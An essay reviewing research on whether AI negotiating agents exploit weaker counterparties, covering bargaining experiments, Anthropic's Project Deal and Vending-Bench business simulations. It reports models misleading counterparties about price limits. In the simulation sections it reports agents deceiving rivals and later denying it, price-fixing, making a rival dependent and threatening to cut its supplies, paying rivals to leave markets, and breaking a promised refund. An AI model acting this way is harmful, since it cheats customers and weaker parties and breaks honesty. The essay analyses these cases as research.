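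The offers fit this account. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. Informed agents opened slightly less aggressively than they did when both sides were informed, and then conceded more. Their final offers were worse for themselves by 13% to 21% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to committing to a tough position, and cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining is often strength.

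The design probably helped the uninformed side. The two price ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and an extreme first offer carried little risk because several rounds remained. The same model also played both sides, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the uninformed agent's stubbornness and how much from the informed agent's willingness to concede.

### Misleading without profiting

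The informed agents weren't especially honest. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully they described their own limits on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against their own interest), where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose minimum was $1.29, presented $1.95 as a "fair price". A Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

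The judge also rated how readily uninformed agents believed what they were told, on a scale where 2 means they evaluate claims critically and 3 means they tend to trust them. Average ratings ranged from 2.25 to 2.69.

A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order, but it classed more statements as outright lies. In the only human check, one of the researchers reviewed 20 trials. The ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring how dishonest the models were.

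To find out whether the messages mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.2 negotiate by exchanging only offers. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. So informed sellers did better when they couldn't talk. Their misleading messages may not have fooled the buyers, or the conversation may have led them to concede.

### What training for profit changed

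Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with nothing added for deception. They trained separate buyers and sellers against the untrained model, using two algorithms.

The trained buyer learned to use information about both sides' price limits. The price fell by about 45% of the surplus when only the buyer was given both limits, as in training, by about 30% when both sides were given them, and by 12% to 21% when the buyer wasn't given the seller's minimum.

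The trained seller raised the price by 33% to 49% of the surplus in every condition, whether or not it was informed. With one algorithm, the average price in the condition the seller had trained on was above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points, which offset some of this seller's gain from higher prices.

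Honesty also fell in the condition each had trained on, by about 0.35 points for the buyer and by 0.44 or 0.72 for the seller, depending on the algorithm. The seller's honesty fell further, by up to 0.85 points, when neither side knew the other's limit. Without messages, the buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared. The seller still got higher prices, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

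Another version trained one model to play both roles against itself. The trained model favoured the seller and completed fewer deals than the untrained model. When one side was better informed, total surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points. Training for profit can therefore make a model harm its counterparty, and it doesn't reliably make the model efficient.

These results come from one small model that did not originally show the advantage for the uninformed side. They show that a profit reward can produce exploitation, but they don't explain why the larger models failed to exploit weaker partners.

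### Knowing what the other side wants

Besides price limits, a negotiator can use information about the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and one side learned what the other cared about most. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior could offer it in exchange for a higher price.

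The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions using Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now well behind the leading ones. Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table shows average results for Qwen, where 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
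|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of benefiting from the information.

The models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when the models made concessions towards those priorities, they usually got nothing they valued in return. Sellers tended to accommodate the other side's preferences, while buyers tended to resist them. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the car model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as those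 who didn't.

The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price, even though the model was supposed to represent its side's interests. GPT-4.1 mini reacted similarly to the prices of nearby houses.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by requiring each agent to name a concession, a demand and a complete package before every offer. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts were no more efficient. The agents could propose a sensible exchange but couldn't plan a series of exchanges around the other side's replies.

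### When full disclosure destroys trades

In the most recent study, *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and told them to maximise their own gains.

One of the games is a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. In a single round, each buyer submits a bid and each seller an asking price, all at the same time. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, everyone knows who values the good most and who can supply it most cheaply. With full information, everyone also knows the exact values and costs.

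Full information reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. The table shows the share of possible gains that some of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auctions almost always paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked. For example, a buyer might value the good at $80 while the seller's cost is $30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $70 and the seller ask $40, and they trade at $55. If both know there is $50 to divide, the buyer might bid $45 and the seller ask $65, so they don't trade and both get nothing. With full information, sellers asked for more in all ten models, and buyers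 offered less in nine. The losses were largest where the potential gains from each trade were largest.

Models in these auctions clearly tried to use the information they had. When the researchers gave exact values to only one side, that side's share of the gains rose in all four models they tested. *Used Car Salesbots?* found the reverse. The auction allows only one offer, so an informed seller has no chance to concede, which may explain part of the difference.

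### Taking almost everything from a counterparty who can't reply

Erdogan and colleagues also ran a two-party price negotiation with a limit of two, four or six messages. With two messages, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, as in the ultimatum game. When GPT-5.1 knew both sides' price limits, its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals if they moved first and 0.4% if the buyer did.

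For other models, the researchers report a fairness score that is 1 for an equal split and 0.04 for a 99–1 split. In the two-message game with full information, agreements averaged 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.02 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5. With six messages, when the second mover could make counter-offers, the averages rose to 0.83 for both GPT-6 models and 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 0.83 corresponds to a split of about 71–29.

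The two-message deals meet both parts of the working definition if the benchmark is an equal split, because the first mover took nearly everything and took much less when the other side could reply. Most models in the earlier ultimatum games were far more generous, but those prompts didn't always tell them to maximise their own gains.

Purely selfish players wouldn't reach the fairer results seen with six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so the first mover also makes the final offer, in message five. It could refuse every counter-offer until then and demand almost everything. Grok 4.7 came closest to this. Its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. GPT-5.1 often raised its demands in its final offer. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 usually reached a more balanced deal instead of using the first mover's advantage.

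In another game, agents exchanged goods, and some pairs of preferences gave one side more opportunity to gain at the other's expense. When that side moved second, giving GPT-6 Sol's agents each other's exact values instead of a ranking raised the favoured side's gain by 11.1% of the possible total and cut the other's by 22.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern. But with Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, exact values helped both sides because the agents found better exchanges.

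### Restraint or lack of skill

Concern for fairness doesn't seem to explain why models leave bargaining advantages unused. An informed agent knows both sides' limits and can calculate an equal split, so if it were trying to be fair, it should aim for about half the surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, informed agents mostly ended up with 30% to 40%. In the car negotiations, buyers were already doing better than sellers, and informing the seller widened the gap. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini gave the entire surplus to one side, regardless of which side was stronger.

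Many informed agents also made misleading claims about their limits, which a negotiator committed to fair treatment would have no reason to do. They seem to have been trying to get more for themselves but bargaining poorly.

Erdogan and colleagues describe mistakes that restraint can't explain. In 13 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and in 11 of them it had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer. In another negotiation, a Sonnet seller with a cost of $22.40 told the buyer that $25 was below its cost, while noting in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of $2.60. It later refused $26 on the last turn, when refusing meant earning nothing.

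Besides fairness and incompetence, a third possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and some of that agreeableness may carry over into bargaining. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research in which models gave in to persistent people and conceded where a human would have held out. The accommodating sellers in the car negotiations fit this description. But an agreeable model concedes most to whoever pushes hardest, so its agreeableness would give little protection to a weak counterparty who doesn't push.

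Lack of skill, perhaps combined with agreeableness, therefore explains most of the older results better than fairness does, but it explains the newest models' results less well. These models took nearly everything in the two-message game, where using the advantage requires only one calculation, so they can exploit a weak counterparty when the best move is obvious. Their more balanced deals in the six-message game could reflect either poor planning or some remaining restraint.

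Several tests could separate these explanations:

- **Change the instructions.** The exchange game's prompt calls the agent's own utility its "sole objective" and states that equal gains are not a goal. Researchers could run the same negotiation with and without those lines. If a model exploits its advantage only when the lines are present, it was able to do so all along.
- **Ask for advice first.** A model could recommend an opening price and a walk-away price before it negotiates. Bad advice would point to a lack of skill. Good advice followed by soft bargaining would point to restraint or agreeableness, although a model can also know the right plan and fail to carry it out.
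- **Use a scripted counterparty.** In self-play, a weakness changes both sides' behaviour. A script that makes the same offers every time, while the prompt changes only its stated alternatives, would show how the model itself responds.
- **Put the model in the weak position.** A fair-minded but capable model should still defend its client against a stronger party. A model that does badly in both positions probably lacks skill.
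- **Allow more reasoning.** Erdogan and colleagues ran their models at a low reasoning setting. If the same models extract more from a weak counterparty when they can think for longer, then poor planning has been protecting that counterparty, and better models are likely to exploit it more.

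## Stronger models bargaining against weaker ones

A person with good alternatives and accurate information can still get a bad price if their representative negotiates badly. When models negotiate for people, a better model therefore gives its user more bargaining power. Many of the experiments described so far paired a model with a copy of itself, so neither side had this advantage. When researchers pair different models, the stronger one often gets more, and some researchers call this exploitation. That term fits if the stronger model uses its opponent's weakness, but not if it would have bargained the same way against anyone.

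### A market with two grades of agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let its model, Claude, buy and sell personal belongings for them for one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each participant for a few minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking participants for approval. Each participant had $100 to spend, and at the end they exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

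The market ran in four parallel versions, only one of which was real. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model, with equal probability. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey. Random assignment matters because people who choose a better model may also own better things or care more about money.

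In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the two mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05. The median price was $12.

Opus asked $60 for one participant's lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed, and it sold for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and came down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus negotiated for the seller and $38 when Haiku did, although the buyer and seller were the same two people.

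### How Anthropic estimated the price difference

Comparing average prices could mislead, because Opus agents may have happened to sell more valuable things. Anthropic therefore compared each item with itself across the markets. In outline, its regression was

price = item + run + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

Here S is 1 if Opus represented the seller and 0 if Haiku did, and B is defined the same way for the buyer. The item term captures an item's typical price, and the run term captures price differences between markets. The regression used all 782 transactions, but only the 161 items that sold at least twice were informative. A simpler comparison used the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average.

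These estimates are imprecise. The reported p-values imply margins of error of about $2.40 for the seller effect and $2 for the buyer effect, so either effect could be less than 50 cents or more than $4.

Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. Opus sellers may have got higher prices partly because they were better at finding buyers who badly wanted an item, not just because they bargained better. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic did not make especially competitive.

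In the regression, upgrading both sides changes the price by only 23 cents (2.68 − 2.45), since the two price advantages nearly cancel. A price advantage transfers money from one side to the other, but the additional deals can create surplus because those trades wouldn't otherwise have happened.

### A disadvantage that clients didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Opus users were 0.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but that difference could be chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

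The survey showed these participants their results from all four markets, while a real customer would see only one price. The owner of the bike, for example, could have seen that it sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another.

However, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The fairness average may also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. If the scale runs from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", the ratings for a Haiku user who paid too much and another who sold too cheaply would cancel out.

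The sums were also small. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone about $14 in total over five or six trades. People ranking their trades may reasonably have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars on each item.

The difference may be even harder to see in retail price negotiations. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. That is $10 on a $500 purchase, but a company that made a million such sales would gain $10 million. The effect may be smaller here because new products, unlike a used ruby, usually have a well-known price.

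The traveller who sold her phone knew she was selling it cheaply, but a client who doesn't know their agent did badly has no reason to complain, give the agent better instructions or switch to another model. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

### Can instructions make up for a weaker model?

If careful instructions could make up for a weaker model, access to the best models would matter less. Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

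Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for those asking prices reduced the difference to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the rest in other ways. The margin of error for buyers is also nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved them as much as having Opus did. Anthropic notes that a study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

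Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) addressed the first problem by varying the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Afterwards, the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

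The main problem in the original market was that agents knew too little about their clients, rather than which models or instructions they used. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same books on their behalf. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of this lack of information, not because the agents traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

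*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a much larger test of instructions, a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other. Warm agents tended to get better results overall. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants had wrongly expected a ruthless agent that "exploited every weakness" to do best. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, however, so a client who asks for toughness may get a larger share of each deal and still do worse overall.

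### Stronger models don't always get the larger share

In Project Deal, both models came from the same company. The supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also paired models from different companies, and the more capable model did not always get more. In each negotiation, a buyer who knows how much demand to expect must agree on a quantity and a total payment with a seller who doesn't. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and grouped the models into three tiers of capability.

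The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy, and updates its beliefs sensibly after each offer. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34% of the best possible amount.

Leaving aside the cost of delay, capability mainly affected how much value the models created. The weakest tier achieved 91.0% of the best possible surplus, compared with 98.9% for the strongest. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the middle tier did so in 0.6% and the strongest never did. Stanford HAI describes a similar failure in which a buyer's agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although the buyer wanted to pay $500.

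A losing contract is worse than an unfair split, because the losing side would have done better to walk away. But it isn't necessarily exploitation. The seller in the supply-chain game doesn't know the buyer's demand, so it can propose a losing contract without realising it. A buyer who accepts a contract on which the seller loses, however, can work out that loss from the payoff formulas in the prompt.

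Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one took the larger share of the surplus, but it did nearly as well against an equal. When GPT-5.2 sold to a copy of itself, the seller took 62% of the surplus and the buyer got 37.9%. When it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2%, only 2.7 percentage points less.

Being the weaker model may be a bigger disadvantage for a seller than for a buyer. Among models from the same provider, swapping which tier sells and which buys shifted the split by roughly 17 points. If the same shift applies to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 would get about 52% when buying from GPT-5-mini, 14 points more than when buying from a copy of itself. One possible reason is that the seller has the harder job, since it has to infer the buyer's demand from the offers.

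Across companies, a model's provider was a better predictor of its share of the surplus than its capability was. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' best models, Google's Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept only 27% as a seller, the lowest share of the three. A firm that bought the most capable model could therefore still get a poor negotiator for its side of the deal.

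Instructions about patience did make a large difference. The prompts stated how patient each side was, and this explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. Rubinstein's theory also predicts that the more patient side will get more. A client could therefore gain by telling an agent to act as though the client were more patient than it really is, although the best level of patience to state varied by model and role.

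This doesn't necessarily contradict Project Deal. In the supply-chain game, each agent knew the other's stated patience and could adjust its offers accordingly. In Project Deal, a client's instruction to bargain aggressively went only to that client's agent. An agent may gain less from a private instruction to be tough than from patience the other side knows about.

### One model that beat the others

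In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) set six models against each other in three games. The models were two versions of Gemini 2.5, three GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the price game, the seller could accept no less than 40 and the buyer could pay no more than 60. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. Claude was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and much worse than GPT-4.1, even though the two score similarly on general benchmarks. General ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model bargains.

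Gemini 2.5 Pro earned more than other models in a multi-turn ultimatum game when it made the first proposal. It averaged 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, a result that Ríos and colleagues describe as disadvantaging the weaker model. It also consistently beat the other models in a resource exchange game when it moved first.

Some of these results depend on the setup. When the researchers had models play copies of themselves and varied the width of the zone of possible agreement from 10 to 90, the seller earned more than the buyer in narrow zones and less in wide ones. The advantage shifted to the buyer at a width of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main price games used a width of only 20, so Claude's success as a seller might not carry over to goods that the buyer values much more than the seller does.

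Ríos and colleagues also found that final prices closely followed opening offers. They measured both as positions within the zone of possible agreement, and the correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. These correlations probably overstate the influence of opening offers. If every negotiation opened at 60 and ended at 50, whatever the two sides' limits were, the opening offer would have no influence, but the two positions would still rise and fall together as the limits changed. However, opening prices also had a strong influence in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

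All these results compare models with other models. *PieArena* (2026) also includes people, with 167 human negotiation sessions from an elite business school alongside more than 25,000 negotiations between models. According to its full title, the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. A post by its researchers, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, reports that their agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. Most customers have no negotiation training, so a person who bargains alone against a company's agent is probably at a larger disadvantage than the students were.

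### Does the stronger model target weakness?

Pei, one of the researchers behind the retail study, told Stanford HAI that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal." Ríos and colleagues write that some models "systematically exploit weaker counterparts". Both claims are based on which side earned more.

Higher earnings can satisfy only the first half of the working definition of exploitation. If the fair price is what two equally good agents would agree on, then Haiku buyers in Project Deal overpaid. But that doesn't show that the sellers used the buyers' weakness.

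A weak buyer can pay more even if the seller never notices the weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong seller always opens at $30 and a weak seller at $20, and that a strong buyer always talks the price down by 40% and a weak buyer by only 20%. This produces the following prices.

| | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $18 | $24 |
| Weak seller | $12 | $16 |

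The weak buyer pays $6 more than the strong buyer when the seller is strong, but only $4 more when the seller is weak. Neither seller changes its behaviour from one buyer to the next, so the larger gap does not mean that the strong seller takes special advantage of weak buyers.

Project Deal produced a similar pattern. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's $2.45 estimate for the effect of the buyer's model. The two averages cover different items, which may explain the difference. The regression can't test whether Opus sellers gain more when the buyer is Haiku, because it assumes that an Opus seller adds the same amount whoever is buying. Adding a separate term for Opus selling to Haiku would test this. But as the invented prices show, even a large effect for that pairing wouldn't prove that Opus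 was targeting Haiku.

Most of the available evidence suggests general bargaining skill or style rather than exploitation of weaker partners. Opus asked $60 for the ruby and Haiku asked $40, but an asking price in a public listing can't depend on who replies to it. In the price game used by Ríos and colleagues, the seller always spoke first, so its opening offer couldn't respond to a weak buyer either. GPT-5.2 took nearly as much from a copy of itself as from GPT-5-mini. Qwen's best model kept 27% as a seller against other companies' models, but Qwen sellers averaged only 30% against copies of themselves. This is consistent with a model that concedes to everyone, though the comparison is only suggestive because the average covers three models with very different results.

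In one conversation that Anthropic published, an Opus seller passed up an obvious chance to exploit a buyer that was also using Opus. The buyer's client had asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. In its listing, the agent said it had up to $100 for a bike and begged for someone to help. The seller suggested about $75 for an old folding bike and settled for $65. It may have been following its own client's asking price, and the buyer's pleading was clearly theatrical.

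Recognising an opponent's poor bargaining is also harder than recognising a disadvantage written into the rules. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message game, the prompt specified the number of messages, so the models could tell that the counterparty could not make a counter-offer. To target a weak model, they would have to infer its weakness from how it writes and what it concedes, then change their offers. The models studied by Cosentino and colleagues made a similar inference about the other side's priorities but rarely profited from it.

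Targeting would be visible in a model's written reasoning if the model noted a partner's weakness and then changed its plan. For example, a seller might write that the buyer has accepted every counter-offer, so there is no need to go below $60. This would be weak evidence of targeting if the seller also refused to go below $60 with stronger buyers, so researchers would also need to compare its offers to weaker and stronger buyers.

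Researchers could test whether a seller exploits weakness by pausing a negotiation and giving copies of the same seller different histories. In one, the buyer has conceded quickly, and in the other it has bargained hard. Both buyers then make the same offer, with the same limits and the same previous price from the seller. If the seller asks for more from the buyer that conceded quickly, it is responding to signs of weakness. A simpler test would keep every message the same and change only whether the prompt identifies the buyer as Haiku or Opus. This would show whether a model takes advantage of a buyer identified as a weaker model, but not whether it can detect weakness from the buyer's behavior.

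In an open market, a strong agent can also target weaker ones by choosing whom to approach. An Opus seller might send more offers to Haiku buyers, or return to one that had overpaid. Completed deals are poor evidence of this, because Haiku buyers may accept offers more often. The first messages agents send would be better evidence, if researchers compared Opus sellers with Haiku sellers offering similar goods.

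Concealing which model a client uses might offer some protection if stronger agents target weak ones, but it would not help if stronger agents simply bargain better. In that case, the client would need a better agent or a market with less room to haggle, such as one with fixed prices.

Neither Anthropic's account of Project Deal nor the study by Ríos and colleagues reports a test of this kind. Both measured prices, payoffs or completed deals, which can't show whether a model targeted weaker partners or was just better at bargaining. A newer Yale University analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models addresses why one agent does better than another. But the university's announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), didn't identify the models or the winner.

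## Year-long business simulations with rivals, suppliers and customers

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose in advance which side would be weak. In a long business simulation, participants can start as equals and become weak later by running out of stock, spending their cash or relying too heavily on someone else. A simulated year also gives a model time to make a rival dependent on it or to withhold money it owes a customer.

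### How the simulation works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. Andon Labs is a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for its site, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten daily payments in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or don't deliver what they promised. Reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

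The prompt tells the model that its main goal is to maximise profits and that the company will "judge" it only on its year-end bank balance. Reports on several runs also quote an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a second-hand account of an Andon Labs post, calls this the model's only instruction, but the published prompt is much longer.

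In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same site. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. The prompt also raises the stakes by telling the agents, according to Anthropic, that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others will be shut down. In the July 2026 games, the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also write to "management", which always sent the same automatic reply and never intervened.

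Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of whether agents stay reliable over long periods. The score doesn't measure fairness. Andon Labs finds misconduct by reading the models' emails, notes and written reasoning, so most of the evidence is individual cases, with a few counts.

### Selling to a rival with an empty machine

In a February 2026 Arena game, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which played as Owen. When Owen ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 wrote, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" Claude World reports that it then sold Owen goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that the highest markup was on KitKats sold at $1.75 each, which means Opus 4.6 had paid $1.00 each. According to Inc., Andon Labs listed the episode among the model's "concerning actions", describing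 it as "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation".

Owen was in the weaker position because an empty machine earns nothing while the daily fee is still due. Its alternative to buying from Opus was to order from a supplier and wait for delivery. Opus had spare goods and no need to sell them that day.

Whether the price was unfair depends on the benchmark. Compared with what Opus had paid its own supplier, Owen paid 75 cents too much for each KitKat. But the price could be fair if the benchmark is an equal split of the surplus. Opus 4.6 had organised an agreement among the four models to charge $2.50 for standard items. If Owen could have sold the KitKats at that price and had no other source, each one was worth $2.50 to Owen and $1.00 to Opus, so the $1.75 Owen paid split the surplus equally. At the lower markups, Owen would have got more than half. If Owen could charge only $2.00,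 however, Opus took three quarters of the surplus.

The written reasoning is good evidence for the other half of the working definition, since Opus wrote that its profit came from Owen's need. But the sale left Owen better off than an empty machine would have, which raises the same puzzle as the example of the buyer who could have walked past the traveller and her phone.

Opus 4.6 also took advantage of its rivals' ignorance. It kept the names of cheap suppliers to itself and deliberately sent competitors to expensive ones. Several simulated months later it denied having done so, according to Futurism. Withholding the names alone would have been ordinary competition, but Opus also gave false guidance to rivals who knew less, which put them at risk of paying more than the market price.

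### Making a rival dependent

The most serious case involves an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Andon Labs tested against Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, this version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate the competitor's prices.

An example with invented numbers shows how the leverage builds. Suppose a rival stops dealing with its own suppliers and buys 100 drinks a week from Mythos at $1.50. It sells them at $2.10 and makes $60. A new supplier would take a week to deliver, so the rival would lose $60 if Mythos stopped selling to it. If Mythos demands that the rival charge $2.50, the rival will obey as long as the lost sales cost it less than $60. The rival could have ignored the same threat while it still had its own suppliers.

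The natural benchmark is what the rival would have earned if it had kept another supplier. The rival could earn less than that even at a reasonable wholesale price, because the pressure is on the prices it charges its own customers. An equal-split or market-price test applied only to the wholesale deal would miss this shortfall. The case fits Vrousalis's definition of exploitation as self-enrichment through domination.

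Anthropic says that neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 behaved this way in the same test. It also says it couldn't give Andon Labs the final version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects that the final model would have behaved at least modestly better in the simulation, because it did somewhat better on Anthropic's own tests of prosocial behaviour. This is a guess, since those tests rarely combine long runs with several competing agents.

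Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a similar plan by Claude Fable 5, tested in June 2026. The model saw a chance to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs reports this as a plan to dictate the rival's pricing, not as a threat that Fable 5 carried out. The rival wasn't yet weak, so the plan alone doesn't meet the working definition. But the model stated its aim before acting, which is unusually direct evidence about awareness.

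Sonnet 4.6 removed its rivals instead of controlling them. Blockworks reports that it paid competitors to leave markets and raised its prices once it had those markets to itself. The competitors took the money willingly, but customers lost out because they no longer had a second seller and so paid more than they had before the rivals left.

Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have a cleaner record, though it did threaten a poorer rival. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports price-fixing but none of the deception or power-seeking that the testers had seen in recent Claude models. In one example of the price-fixing, Opus 4.8 wrote that it and an ally had much deeper reserves and that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom," and asked Eastport to return to the agreed prices.

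Eastport was weaker because it couldn't afford to lose money for as long as the others. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the player who can wait longer gets more without threatening anyone. Opus 4.8 used that advantage to make an explicit threat, so its improvement may be smaller than the label "no power-seeking" suggests.

### Refusing refunds

Opus 4.6 promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund after she told it her Snickers bar had expired, but never paid her. In its reasoning, it wrote that "every dollar counts", then decided that the time spent answering more emails would be worth more than $3.50. In its year-end review, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated savings of hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World.

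Bonnie was weak because she had already paid and the simulation gave her no effective way to get her money back. Opus had promised her $3.50 and she got nothing, so we can judge the outcome against that promise without a theory of fair division.

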